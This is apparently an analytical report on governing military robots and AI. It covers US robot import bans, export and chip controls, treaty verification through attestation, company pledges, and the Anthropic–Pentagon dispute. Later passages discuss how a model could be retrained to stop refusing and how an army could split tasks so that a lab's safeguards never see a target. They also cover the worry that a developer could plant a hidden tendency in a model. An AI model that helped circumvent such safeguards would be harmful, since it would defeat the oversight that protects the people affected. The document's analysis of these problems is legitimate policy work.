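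This could change quickly. Models improved between the two robot-dog experiments in less than a year, and Berman and colleagues expect them to respond faster and improve further. Anthropic has also worked with the company Andon Labs on Drone-Bench, which tests whether general models can fly a drone that locates and follows a target, as in aerial surveillance. A more informative test for armies would have a general model make deliveries with several vehicles over rough ground while testers cut the link at random and try to deceive the model. If models could finish most deliveries under those conditions without human help, one of the main reasons to expect a long wait would no longer apply.

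## Whether trade controls can govern robot hardware

A government that wanted to slow down military robots could try to control the machines and their parts, regardless of which AI models run them. The United States and China both have rules on robot hardware, but most of these rules serve other purposes, and news reports often confuse three very different tools. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reports a House vote on a bill about what the American military may use. Despite the article's headline, the bill would still let shops and factories buy Chinese robots.

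An export control stops a product, design or piece of software from leaving the country without a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department issues licences for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the State Department issues them for weapons. Export control is the only one of the three tools aimed at what a foreign army can build, and it works only if that army can't buy or make a substitute.

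An import ban keeps foreign products out of the home market. Regulators enforce it by refusing the approvals a product needs, and customs officers enforce it by stopping the product at the border. A foreign manufacturer can lose customers and the data their robots would have collected, but the army of its own country can still buy its robots.

A limit on government purchases is applied by the officials who sign public agencies' contracts. It can change which robots American soldiers use, and may slow adoption if the permitted robots are scarce or expensive. It has almost no effect on a rival's army.

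### The July 2026 import ban

On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment considered a security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone may import, market or sell them, and new models of listed equipment cannot get it. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), a group of agencies convened by the White House made the security judgment and sent its findings to the FCC on July 27, and the law then required the commission to act.

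The ban covers much more than humanoids and robot dogs. *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, sets out the definition. The device must move on the ground, operate at a distance from a person, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms). It must also have a sensor, controlling software, and a data connection of at least 200 kilobits a second. Warehouse carriers, delivery robots and the heavier robot vacuum cleaners qualify. The definition leaves out fixed factory arms, connected cars and lorries, underwater vehicles, medical devices, and flying drones, which have had their own entry on the Covered List since December 2025.

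The ban treats a robot as "foreign-produced" unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components make up more than 65 percent of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. If a company in Ohio assembles a humanoid from $20,000 worth of parts, of which $12,000 worth are American and the rest German and Japanese, the robot counts as foreign because the American share is only 60 percent. Parts from allies do not count toward the threshold, and a new robot from Estonia faces the same ban as one from China.

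There are several ways around the ban:

- **Existing models.** Companies can keep importing and selling models that the FCC approved before July 28, as long as they don't change the hardware. Alden, in *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, gives the example of the Unitree G1, the Chinese humanoid that most American researchers use.
- **Federal purchases.** A fact sheet from the FCC (2026) states that the decision does not affect sales to the federal government or its use of robots.
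- **Individual approval.** The Department of War (the Pentagon) can exempt a device or a class of devices. Manufacturers must apply by January 1, 2028, disclose their owners and suppliers, and present a plan for moving production to the United States.
- **Testing.** A company or research institution can import up to 4,000 units of each model for testing and development. The FCC has proposed cutting this to 40.

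The government has granted exemptions. In August the FCC announced approvals for certain foreign drones and routers. In October TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reported that Intel had received a waiver for foreign-made factory robots.

Under the FCC's ordinary rules, listing a robot would have blocked even security patches for models already on sale. The commission waived those rules until at least January 1, 2029, for updates that protect consumers. The waiver was sensible, since unpatched robots are easier to hack. But it means foreign manufacturers can still send software to thousands of robots in American buildings, and the RAND researchers feared a corrupted update most.

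### Spying, sabotage and dependence

The agencies gave two main reasons for the ban. They found that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the American economy and national security, and that networked robots create a cybersecurity risk. They warned that hostile actors could use the robots' data to "surveil Americans" or "remotely commandeer the robots". According to Sidley, their evidence included a flaw discovered in 2026 that exposed camera images and interior maps from thousands of household robots.

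None of these reasons concerns the pace of AI development. The definition of a robot mentions AI models, including models that run remotely, but the ban applies based on where the hardware comes from. It would cover a German robot running an American model, but not a robot that was built in Texas from American parts and runs a model trained in Beijing. The Pentagon asks about the origin of a robot's software only when a manufacturer applies for an exemption.

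The ban is also industrial policy. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) quotes the agencies describing exemptions as a way to help producers "while they work to onshore manufacturing". Alden, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, welcomes this. He argues that no American company can rationally invest in a cheap, open humanoid while competing with subsidised Chinese ones, and that the ban creates demand for an "American Unitree". He also compares continuing to import highly autonomous foreign robots to bringing foreign soldiers into American homes and factories.

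If Alden is right, the ban will eventually speed up American robotics, including military robotics. It could slow development first, because few American manufacturers can meet the 65 percent threshold with today's suppliers. Alden calls the American component industry underdeveloped and wants the Pentagon to exempt companies that use parts from allied countries to assemble robots in the United States.

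The ban will probably have little effect on China. *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) quotes Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at the financial research firm Morningstar, who said the ban removes an important future market but "will not materially slow China's overall humanoid development", citing China's large manufacturing base and other export markets. Alden supports the ban but expects it to barely change demand for Unitree's next generation in the near term, because most American buyers of foreign humanoids are researchers, who can still import them for testing. Neither was assessing the Chinese army, which can buy from the same factories as before.

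China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of stretching the definition of national security to suppress Chinese companies, and promised "all measures necessary" to defend them. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, called the ban protectionism that would hurt American companies and consumers. The ban is partly protectionist, since a rule aimed only at Chinese spying would not need to exclude robots from Germany. But a robot that has cameras and receives software updates from abroad is also a security problem, especially in a power station.

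### Two purchase bills and an unfinished trade inquiry

The FCC's ban exempts federal purchases, so it would not itself stop the Pentagon from buying a new Chinese humanoid that an American shop could not sell. The GUARD Act (Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment) is section 163 of the House version of the annual defence bill. According to Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's blog, it would bar the Defense Department from buying humanoids produced by foreign adversaries, including China. Its practical effect may be small, because it does not apply to robot dogs or tracked vehicles, and other procurement rules already restrict much of what the department can buy from China.

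The House passed the bill on July 22. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House text with a separate version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Congress has to agree on one text before the GUARD Act can become law.

The American Security Robotics Act, a separate bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, would go further by applying to the whole federal government and to ground robots in general. Neither bill would restrict private buyers, and neither would limit how many robots the Pentagon buys from American companies or how much autonomy it gives those robots.

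The broadest American inquiry into robots is a trade investigation. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department opened a Section 232 investigation of robots and industrial machinery on September 2, 2025, and announced it three weeks later. White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery* (2025) lists the department's questions for the public, including whether other countries could cut off supplies and whether foreigners could "weaponize the capabilities" of machines they had built.

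President Trump responded to the findings on October 28, 2026, with a proclamation that orders trade talks but sets no tariffs, according to *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says* (Stan, 2026). The proclamation states that the country needs these machines to build aircraft, tanks, ships and munitions, and that American companies do not make enough of them. If the talks fail, the president can still impose tariffs, quotas or fees.

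The United States treated drones more harshly than factory robots. Trump signed a proclamation imposing tariffs on imported drones and their parts on August 13, according to *Trump Administration Imposes Section 232 Tariffs on Drones and Their Parts*, from the law firm Wiley. One plausible reason is that tariffs on factory robots would raise the cost of building the American factories meant to replace imports. Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, finds that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion worth of machine tools it used in 2025, including many of the most precise ones. An American company that wants to make gears for robot joints may first need to import a grinding machine.

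| Measure | Type | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered List decision | Import ban | New models of foreign-produced mobile ground robots | In force since July 28, 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Purchase limit | Defense Department purchases of humanoids from adversary countries | Passed the House in the defence bill; not yet law |
| American Security Robotics Act | Purchase limit | Federal use of ground robots from adversary countries | A bill; not yet law |
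| Section 232 inquiry | Possible tariffs, quotas or fees | Robots, industrial machinery and their parts | Talks under way; the 180-day window ends on April 26, 2027 |

### What export rules cover

Export rules barely cover walking robots. The most important international control lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member countries agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control and then apply the controls through their own laws. The dual-use list includes robots built to work safely around explosive munitions, withstand very high radiation, or operate above 30,000 metres. The munitions list adds robots specially designed for military use. An ordinary warehouse humanoid fits none of these descriptions, even if it could hold a rifle.

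Drones face broader controls. The dual-use list covers those that can fly out of their operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least half an hour if they can also take off and stay stable in strong gusts. A small attack drone that flies for 15 minutes falls below both limits. The list also covers good thermal cameras, though the rules are lighter for those that record no more than nine images a second. Such controls generally don't cover the ordinary electric motors that move a robot's joints.

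The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries, covers missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its members are supposed to refuse almost all exports of systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and they apply looser rules to smaller long-range drones. The regime doesn't cover ground robots. Russia belongs to both the regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, while China belongs to neither. Both groups change their control lists only by consensus, so a new control on robots through either group would need Russia's agreement and still would not bind China, the largest producer.

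A government can also restrict exports according to the buyer, by requiring licences for sales to a foreign army or to companies that supply it. This suits dual-use robots better than a list of technical features, but it depends on knowing who the final buyer is. The Pentagon recently put Unitree on its list of companies with ties to the Chinese military, but that list mainly affects the Pentagon's own contracts and does not stop Americans from selling parts to Unitree.

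### The chips that robots carry

If the United States wanted to slow Chinese robotics with export controls, the robots' onboard processors would be an obvious target. Several Chinese manufacturers use Nvidia's Jetson modules, which are small computers for robots.

The current American rules target data centres. They define a chip's total processing performance as its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The Jetson AGX Orin performs about 140 trillion and scores about 1,100, less than a quarter of the threshold.

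A threshold low enough to cover the Orin would also affect chips for cars, cameras and farm machines, which companies sell in far larger numbers. Chinese companies that make their own processors for these uses would gain customers. Small modules are also easy to resell. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that ran its AI on a Jetson Orin inside a Chinese-made computer, although American rules already banned such exports to Russia.

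Chip controls would most hinder robots that need a large model on board. They would have little effect on remotely operated vehicles and drones with simple image trackers, the machines armies use most today.

### China's controls on magnets and drone parts

China has stronger means of slowing other countries' robots. Robot joints need small, powerful motors, which usually contain rare-earth magnets, and China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Later that month, Musk said the rules had affected Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, because Chinese officials wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used for military purposes. Tesla could give that assurance for its own robots, but neither Tesla nor China could easily check how later owners used them.

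China also controls drone exports. It began requiring licences for some drones and parts in September 2023, and a year later it banned the export of any civilian drone that the exporter knows is for military use. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold to Taiwan. Skydio lost its main source of batteries and had to ration them to one per drone while it looked for new suppliers.

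Skydio's case shows that a control on parts can slow production within weeks. The effect fades as the buyer finds other suppliers, which takes much longer for magnets than for batteries because new mines, refineries and magnet plants take years to build. Using such controls also hurts China, since every interruption gives its customers a reason to pay more for parts from elsewhere.

The American import ban encourages American companies to build more robots, which increases their need for magnets that Beijing can withhold under its export controls. Sun argues that the real bottleneck is in the robots' components, the materials inside them, and the machines that make them, rather than in the finished robots.

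### What controls on drones achieved

Governments have tried all these methods on drones, with results that vary by the size of the drone.

The Missile Technology Control Regime restrained sales of large armed drones, but mainly American ones. The United States turned down several Middle Eastern governments, including Jordan, which then bought armed drones from China. In 2020 the United States began interpreting the regime more loosely for slower drones, partly because it was losing customers without preventing the spread of the weapons.

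Canada tried to control exports of a single part, the camera system that Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 drone used to find and mark targets. It suspended exports in 2020 and cancelled the permits in 2021 after finding that Azerbaijan had used the cameras in its war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. The control had a real chance of working because the Canadian system had few good substitutes, but the drone's manufacturer switched to a Turkish camera and kept selling the TB2 around the world.

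Controls on small drones have done even less. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian market, stopped doing business in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. Both armies kept using its drones by the thousand because volunteers and resellers bought them in other countries. Iran built its Shahed attack drones partly from Western electronics despite sanctions, and Russia now makes its own version in large numbers.

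American import and purchase limits have mostly changed what Americans buy. The Pentagon began moving away from Chinese drones years before the FCC put foreign models on the Covered List. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the FCC has since proposed stopping imports of even previously approved models if they are "military-grade". These measures may help American manufacturers and reduce spying, but they haven't stopped other armies from getting drones.

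The controls probably made good sensors and engines more expensive and harder to replace, and a six-month delay matters to an army at war. But they failed to keep drones away from any determined country for long. Ground robots are likely to follow the pattern of small drones, since workshops can build simple ones from motors, batteries and cameras that many civilians also buy. Controls are more likely to work on jet-sized combat drones, because few companies can make their engines.

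### Robots compared with AI chips

Supporters of limits on frontier models often point out that chips are unusually easy to control. Robots differ from them on almost every point that matters:

| | Advanced AI chips | Ground robots |
|---|---|---|
| Number of makers | A few designers, who mostly depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC | Many; China's planning agency counted over 150 humanoid makers in 2025 |
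| Chokepoint parts | The most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes | Rare-earth magnets, mostly from China; precision gears and screws, from several countries |
| Ease of hiding | Difficult in large numbers, because they need power and cooling | Easy, in any warehouse, farm or garage |
| Civilian use | Widespread, but concentrated in data centres | Spread across factories, shops and homes |

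The chokepoints in the supply of chips and robots differ in how narrow they are and who controls them. The United States and its allies control the machines that make the best chips, so they can limit China's supply without its consent. China has the advantage in robot magnets, so a limit on robots would need its cooperation from the start, and each government would need a way to check that the other was complying.

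### Counting 10,000 walking robots

Suppose two countries agree that each may have no more than 2,000 military humanoids. An inspector visits one country and counts 10,000 humanoids, all the same model. The government declares that 2,000 belong to the army and 8,000 carry boxes in warehouses. The army's robots differ only in their software, which is for patrolling, following soldiers and handling weapons rather than finding shelves.

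Suppose a country has as many declared military robots as a treaty allows, plus 8,000 civilian humanoids. If the treaty counts every humanoid, the country is 8,000 over the limit and would have to scrap useful civilian machines. If it counts only declared military robots, the country complies but could install the army's software on the other 8,000 overnight. The other side couldn't use either count to work out how many robot soldiers it might face next month.

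Visible features can help inspectors classify some robots as military. A tracked vehicle needs a mount for its machine gun, which an inspector can photograph, and armour and military radios are also visible. Humanoids are the hardest to classify because they can use equipment made for people, which is also why they appeal to armies. A humanoid can pick up a soldier's weapon, so it may need no modification.

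Inspectors could check the software on a random sample of the robots. If 500 of the 10,000 secretly contained military software, a sample of 59 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 50 did, the sample would have to be about 600. Sampling fails if the government waits until the inspectors have left to install the software, because all 8,000 warehouse robots would have none when inspected and could still be converted to military use afterward.

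Inspecting every machine would be far harder. At half an hour each, checking one million robots once would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 inspectors working for a year, and the results would be out of date after the next update. RAND prefers rules based on where a robot works to blanket restrictions. Such rules would reduce the work, because inspectors could concentrate on robots near bases, ports and government buildings.

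One technical answer is remote attestation, which companies already use to check computers. The developer registers a digital fingerprint of each approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. When a robot starts, a secure chip inside it calculates the fingerprint of the loaded software. An inspector's computer sends the robot a random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the robot's owner from replaying an old answer. Inspectors could check thousands of machines in an hour and repeat the check every day.

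The government could still cheat by connecting a second computer to the motors or by replacing the secure chip, so inspectors would need to open some robots and look for tampering. Armies would also be reluctant to let a foreign computer query their robots, because the queries might reveal the robots' locations. And a fingerprint identifies a program without showing everything the program can do. If one general model could run both warehouse robots and military robots, the two might differ only by a single instruction, and their software would have the same fingerprint.

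In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a different kind of check for a possible treaty on autonomous weapons. Each armed machine would keep a sealed record of every attack, including what the operator saw and did, and the government would deposit a digital fingerprint of the record at the time. If somebody later questioned an attack, investigators could demand the full record and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it. This would not limit the number of robots or prevent the first illegal attack, but it would let investigators check whether a person decided to fire, which they could not learn by counting robots.

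Governments that wanted a numerical limit could start with vehicles with gun mounts, launchers for attack drones, and the units that train with them, all of which are harder to disguise than the purpose of a humanoid robot. An army that had never trained with its 8,000 warehouse robots could not rely on them in battle the day after a software update. Satellites and inspectors can observe large exercises, though a country could do some of the training unseen, in simulation.

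## Whether companies and governments hold to limits they set

Inspectors could not easily tell a warehouse humanoid from a military one, so limits on military robots depend heavily on whether the people who build, sell and buy robots keep their own promises. Companies have made several such promises since 2018, and enough time has passed to check whether they kept them.

### The robot makers' pledge of 2022

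In October 2022 six companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots: Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprints their letter. The companies wrote it after people posted videos of guns strapped to commercially available robots, including some of the signatories' products.

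The signatories pledged not to weaponize their robots or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so. They also pledged to review what customers intended to do with the robots "when possible", and to look into technical features that could make misuse harder. They said they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves. The letter named no one to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking the pledge.

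Other companies did not adopt this limit. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs that did not sign the pledge, had shown one with a rifle on its back at an army trade fair in Washington a year before the pledge. In 2024, US Marine special operations troops were testing the company's robots with remotely operated guns. By the start of December, Michigan Tech had noted a video of a drone setting down a Chinese robot dog with a machine gun. Foundation, which started in 2024, rejects the idea behind the pledge. According to Duncan, it released footage in May 2026 of its Phantom humanoid loading a mortar.

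Unitree has the most doubtful record of the six. The robot dog that Chinese troops took to Cambodia with a rifle in 2024 resembled its models, and the Pentagon lists the company among firms with ties to the Chinese military. Neither fact establishes that Unitree broke its word, since an army can buy a robot from a reseller and add the gun itself. A manufacturer that sells thousands of cheap machines can hardly review what every buyer intends. It could build in a way to disable armed robots remotely, but that would create a hidden control channel, which RAND's researchers fear an attacker would use.

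The pledge may well have kept some good engineers and designs out of the arms business, but it did not make armed robot dogs scarce, because a robot dog needs little modification to carry a gun and several companies were willing to supply one.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Palantir later took over much of the work, and Maven grew into the targeting system that American forces used in Iran.

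In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Five months later Google signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026) obtained the contract papers through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

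Google kept its limit for almost seven years. This was easy while the company had little military business to lose, and Google dropped the limit when the Pentagon began buying general AI models in earnest. The limit was part of principles Google had written for itself, and no law or contract prevented the company from removing it.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic was already doing extensive military work when its dispute with the Pentagon began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had special versions called Claude Gov. The terms for Claude Gov allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary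 Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both restrictions were in force.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans, a problem that a better model would not fix. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given how grave a mistake would be. Anthropic could reverse that second judgment when Claude improves.

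Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called the concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27. Congress created that label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions, which would treat Anthropic as indispensable to the armed forces rather than a danger to them.

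Anthropic refused on February 26. It had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, even dealings unrelated to defence. Hiebert cites press reports that, only hours later, American forces relied on Claude for operations in Iran.

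The government's later conduct also fits badly with a fear of sabotage. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, news organisations reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on the day Anthropic was banned. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it has three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk.

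| | Terms Anthropic insisted on | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data (wording added on March 2) |
| Where the model runs | On systems belonging to the Pentagon or its contractors | In the cloud only, never on devices in the field |
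| What the developer can check | Nothing directly, since it cannot see the military's prompts | OpenAI runs its own safeguards, and cleared employees take part |

OpenAI's contract is weaker than its red line on weapons. The red line has no exceptions, while the contract prohibits AI control of weapons only where other rules already require human control. Since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass the Pentagon's review, using AI in such a weapon might not violate the contract. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes cannot loosen the limit. But this does not address weapons that the existing directive already permits.

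OpenAI's technical limits look stronger, but they may not prevent a model from planning an attack. OpenAI's national security chief argued, in a post that Hiebert quotes, that autonomous systems need a model running on the device. That is true for the last stretch of a drone's flight, but not for planning. A model in a data centre could pick fifty targets and assign one to each of fifty drones, which could then finish the attack without the model. To prevent this, OpenAI's safeguards would have to recognise that the request was for planning an attack.

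Outsiders cannot check how these safeguards work in practice. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the final version, then retracted this. The government blacked out the entire corresponding section of the February 27 agreement.

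The head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest within days. Other resignations and a wave of protests followed. In August OpenAI published principles saying it would not support systems that use force "without appropriate levels of human authorization". The phrase closely resembles the Pentagon's flexible standard of appropriate human judgment. By November a former Pentagon official, Caroline Zier, was leading the company's work on military limits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

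xAI also supplied its Grok models. By September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude, Michael told reporters, and it had switched all of Maven months before. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Anthropic's and found Grok far faster than both. He had every reason to praise the replacements, but nobody has shown that the change cost the military much.

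### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had excluded it under two laws. It won in California on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The government's main technical worry was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not, because a deployed model does not change, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test any new model before it replaces the old one. The judge added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

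A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Manipulation while a model is being built is harder to rule out than interference with one already in use. Judges cannot inspect a neural network for a hidden tendency to avoid fighting, and the Pentagon's testers might miss one too. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

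On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while the California ruling against the wider boycott still stands.

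The dispute also tested limits on the government. Under "all lawful uses", the only restraints on a military robot are the ones the state accepts for itself. The government obeyed the California court that had suspended the boycott in the spring, but it used a second law to keep the company out. The court's order limited the punishment without protecting the contract.

People with otherwise very different views doubt that companies should set such limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of essential AI creates too much uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions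 in war that are the duty of states. These objections are a good argument for legislation, but a weaker one for requiring a company to sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail.

### Whether refusal only moves the work elsewhere

Hegseth's remark about other vendors contains the usual argument against refusing. If the Pentagon can buy an equivalent model elsewhere, a scrupulous company loses the contract and its influence, and the Pentagon ends up with a supplier that cares less. The opposing argument is that refusal sets terms that later contracts have to address, gives the public information it would not otherwise have, and slows adoption while the Pentagon looks for a substitute.

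If refusal only moves the work to another supplier, that supplier would probably step in quickly, perform about as well and accept looser limits. If refusal has lasting effects, the army would probably lose time or ability, rivals would adopt similar limits, or lawmakers would act.

The evidence on speed favours the first argument. OpenAI signed on the same day. The Pentagon had given itself 180 days from early March to remove Claude, and expected to finish about four weeks late. Maven also went to a substitute after Google's refusal, but at that time the substitute had to build much of the system, and the Pentagon could not just switch to another general model.

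One refusal may make the next one weaker. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had relied on one model, and made getting several his first priority. If each capable supplier has a 50 percent chance of refusing some use, an army with one supplier has a 50 percent chance of going without. With four suppliers that decide independently, that chance falls to about 6 percent. In practice they do not decide independently. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and if staff at every laboratory pressed for the same limit, a joint refusal would be much more likely than that. The chance to win a contract that a rival has lost makes a joint refusal less likely. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University whom Hiebert quotes, warned that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical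 line "starts a race to the bottom".

It is unclear whether the Pentagon's work went to a more careless supplier when it moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI's wording on weapons is looser than Anthropic's, but OpenAI runs the system its rule covers, so at least on paper it can monitor use better. Anthropic had no way to see whether the Pentagon kept to its limits. Which company's approach restrains the military more depends on what OpenAI's safeguards block, and that is secret.

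The second argument is strongest on public information. Anthropic's refusal put a leading developer's view that its own model was unfit for autonomous killing into a court record, and brought a hidden contract negotiation to the attention of Congress. After the dispute, Senator Gillibrand proposed limits on autonomous weapons, the strictest of which failed in committee. OpenAI may also have won its clauses more easily because the Pentagon wanted to show that a reasonable company could reach a deal, though nobody outside the talks can know what OpenAI would have obtained otherwise.

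One company's refusal has so far delayed the military use of AI by months at most. It has had more effect on what people argue about and on what rivals feel obliged to promise. A refusal would probably delay an army longer if the company had a skill its rivals lacked. No company has that advantage in general models any more, though some may still have it in some robot hardware.

Refusal is also expensive, which affects how many companies will try it. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It could survive that because it was gaining many civilian customers, but a small robot company with one military customer could not survive losing that customer. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in asking for a rehearing,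 argued that the Washington ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands.

### Limits after a model leaves the laboratory

Even an AI company that keeps to its own limits may be unable to enforce them on its customers. Claude reached the Pentagon largely through partners such as Palantir. Anthropic's usage policy bound these partners by contract, but the company could not read the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it was running there. It could only withhold the next model, which would matter little because the Pentagon had three other suppliers.

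One of the Pentagon's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had raised questions with a software contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael cited the episode as one reason for calling the company hostile. If a supplier cannot see how a partner uses its model and angers the customer by asking, it will learn of a breach mainly from news reports.

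A laboratory that runs the model on its own servers can see more of how it is used and can cut a customer off. Monitoring is harder for robots than for chatbots, because an order to a robot often looks harmless out of context. A request to send vehicle 3 to a crossroads by noon reads the same whether the vehicle carries water or a machine gun. An army could also divide the work, with the frontier model planning routes, a small model on the vehicle choosing targets and a third program firing. The laboratory's model would then have directed part of an autonomous attack without any target appearing in the data its safeguards check.

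Software is harder still to control. Once engineers have used a frontier model to write a tracking program for 10,000 drones, the laboratory that developed the model has no access to the drones. The laboratory could train its model to refuse to help with such code, but a program that keeps a moving lorry in the centre of a picture is equally useful to a traffic authority or a film crew.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run it without the developer's permission. The licence can ban military use, but a foreign army has little reason to obey it, and users can often cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing requests. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers in China, some of them at institutes of the Chinese military, had used Meta's Llama to build a chatbot for military intelligence, although Meta's terms forbade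 military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not recall the model. Within days, it had opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.
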